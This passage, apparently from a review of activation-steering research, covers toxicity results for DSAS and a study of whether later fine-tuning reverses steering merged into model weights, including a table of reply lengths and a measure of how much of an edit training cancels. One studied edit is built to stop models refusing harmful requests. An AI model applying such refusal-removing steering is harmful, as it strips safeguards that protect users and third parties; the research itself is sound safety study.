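The figures measure how toxic the generated text was. DSAS lowered toxicity in every case, and also with a third steering method. But it didn't always beat simpler switches. On the larger Qwen model, CAST, which turns steering either on or off, reached 11.1%, lower than LinEAS with DSAS.

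The strengths were also chosen from the same scores that the table reports. When Raj tested settings on new data, many exceeded the capability budget they had been chosen to meet, so some of these strengths may too.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did not compare DSAS with LoRA, which can also learn to have little effect on neutral text. DSAS gives a fixed vector this ability explicitly, using a set of examples to protect. A fair comparison would use a LoRA adapter trained with the same protected examples.

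### Whether later fine-tuning undoes steering in the weights

Developers who release a model's weights may fold steering into them so that users can't simply switch it off. Users often fine-tune such models, though, which could accidentally undo the change. Glass and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had this effect on five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

One of their targets was brevity. They found a direction that separates prompts that ask for a brief answer from prompts that don't, and strengthened it in the weights with the formula above. They then trained all of each model's weights further, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning used about 262,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The reinforcement learning used prompts from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and another model scored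 the replies. The table shows the average reply length in tokens on 300 prompts that asked for a very brief summary.

| Model | Original | Steered | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
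| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

All five models still gave short replies after reinforcement learning. With the same training but no steering, replies averaged 95.9 tokens, so the training alone can't explain the short replies.

The average after supervised training obscures differences between the models. The three Llama models stayed brief, Qwen lost most of the effect, and SOLAR went back to its original length. Glass and colleagues report no reply lengths for models trained without steering in this half of the experiment, so the answers in OpenOrca may have taught the Llama models to write briefly. If so, the steering effect might not have survived as well as the table suggests.

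They also checked whether training had removed the edit itself. Let E be the change that steering made to the weights and U the change that later training made. The share of the edit that training reversed is

$$-\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two changes and adds up the products. The fraction is 0 if training moved the weights at right angles to the edit, and 1 if it cancelled the edit completely. The highest value across both targets and both kinds of training was 0.79%, so training brought back SOLAR's long replies while removing almost none of the edit.

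Training must have changed something else that outweighs the edit, although the experiment didn't identify what. A developer who finds the edit intact in the weights still can't conclude that the model behaves as intended. Conversely, fine-tuning a model until it behaves normally again adds a second change on top of the first rather than restoring the original weights.

The content of the training data seems to matter. The other edit was meant to stop the models from refusing harmful requests, and about 0.1% of OpenOrca's examples are refusals, which work against this edit. Supervised training undid 69% of the edit's effect on average, while reinforcement learning undid only 2%. But the two kinds of training also differed in their data and settings, and nobody has varied the share of opposing examples while keeping everything else fixed.

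Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time where the server allows it, because the developer can compute a new vector after each round of fine-tuning. The developer still needs to test the new vector, since the old coefficient may have a different effect on the updated model. Glass and colleagues didn't train any models to be brief for comparison, so it is unknown whether brevity from steering lasts longer than brevity from fine-tuning or a merged LoRA.
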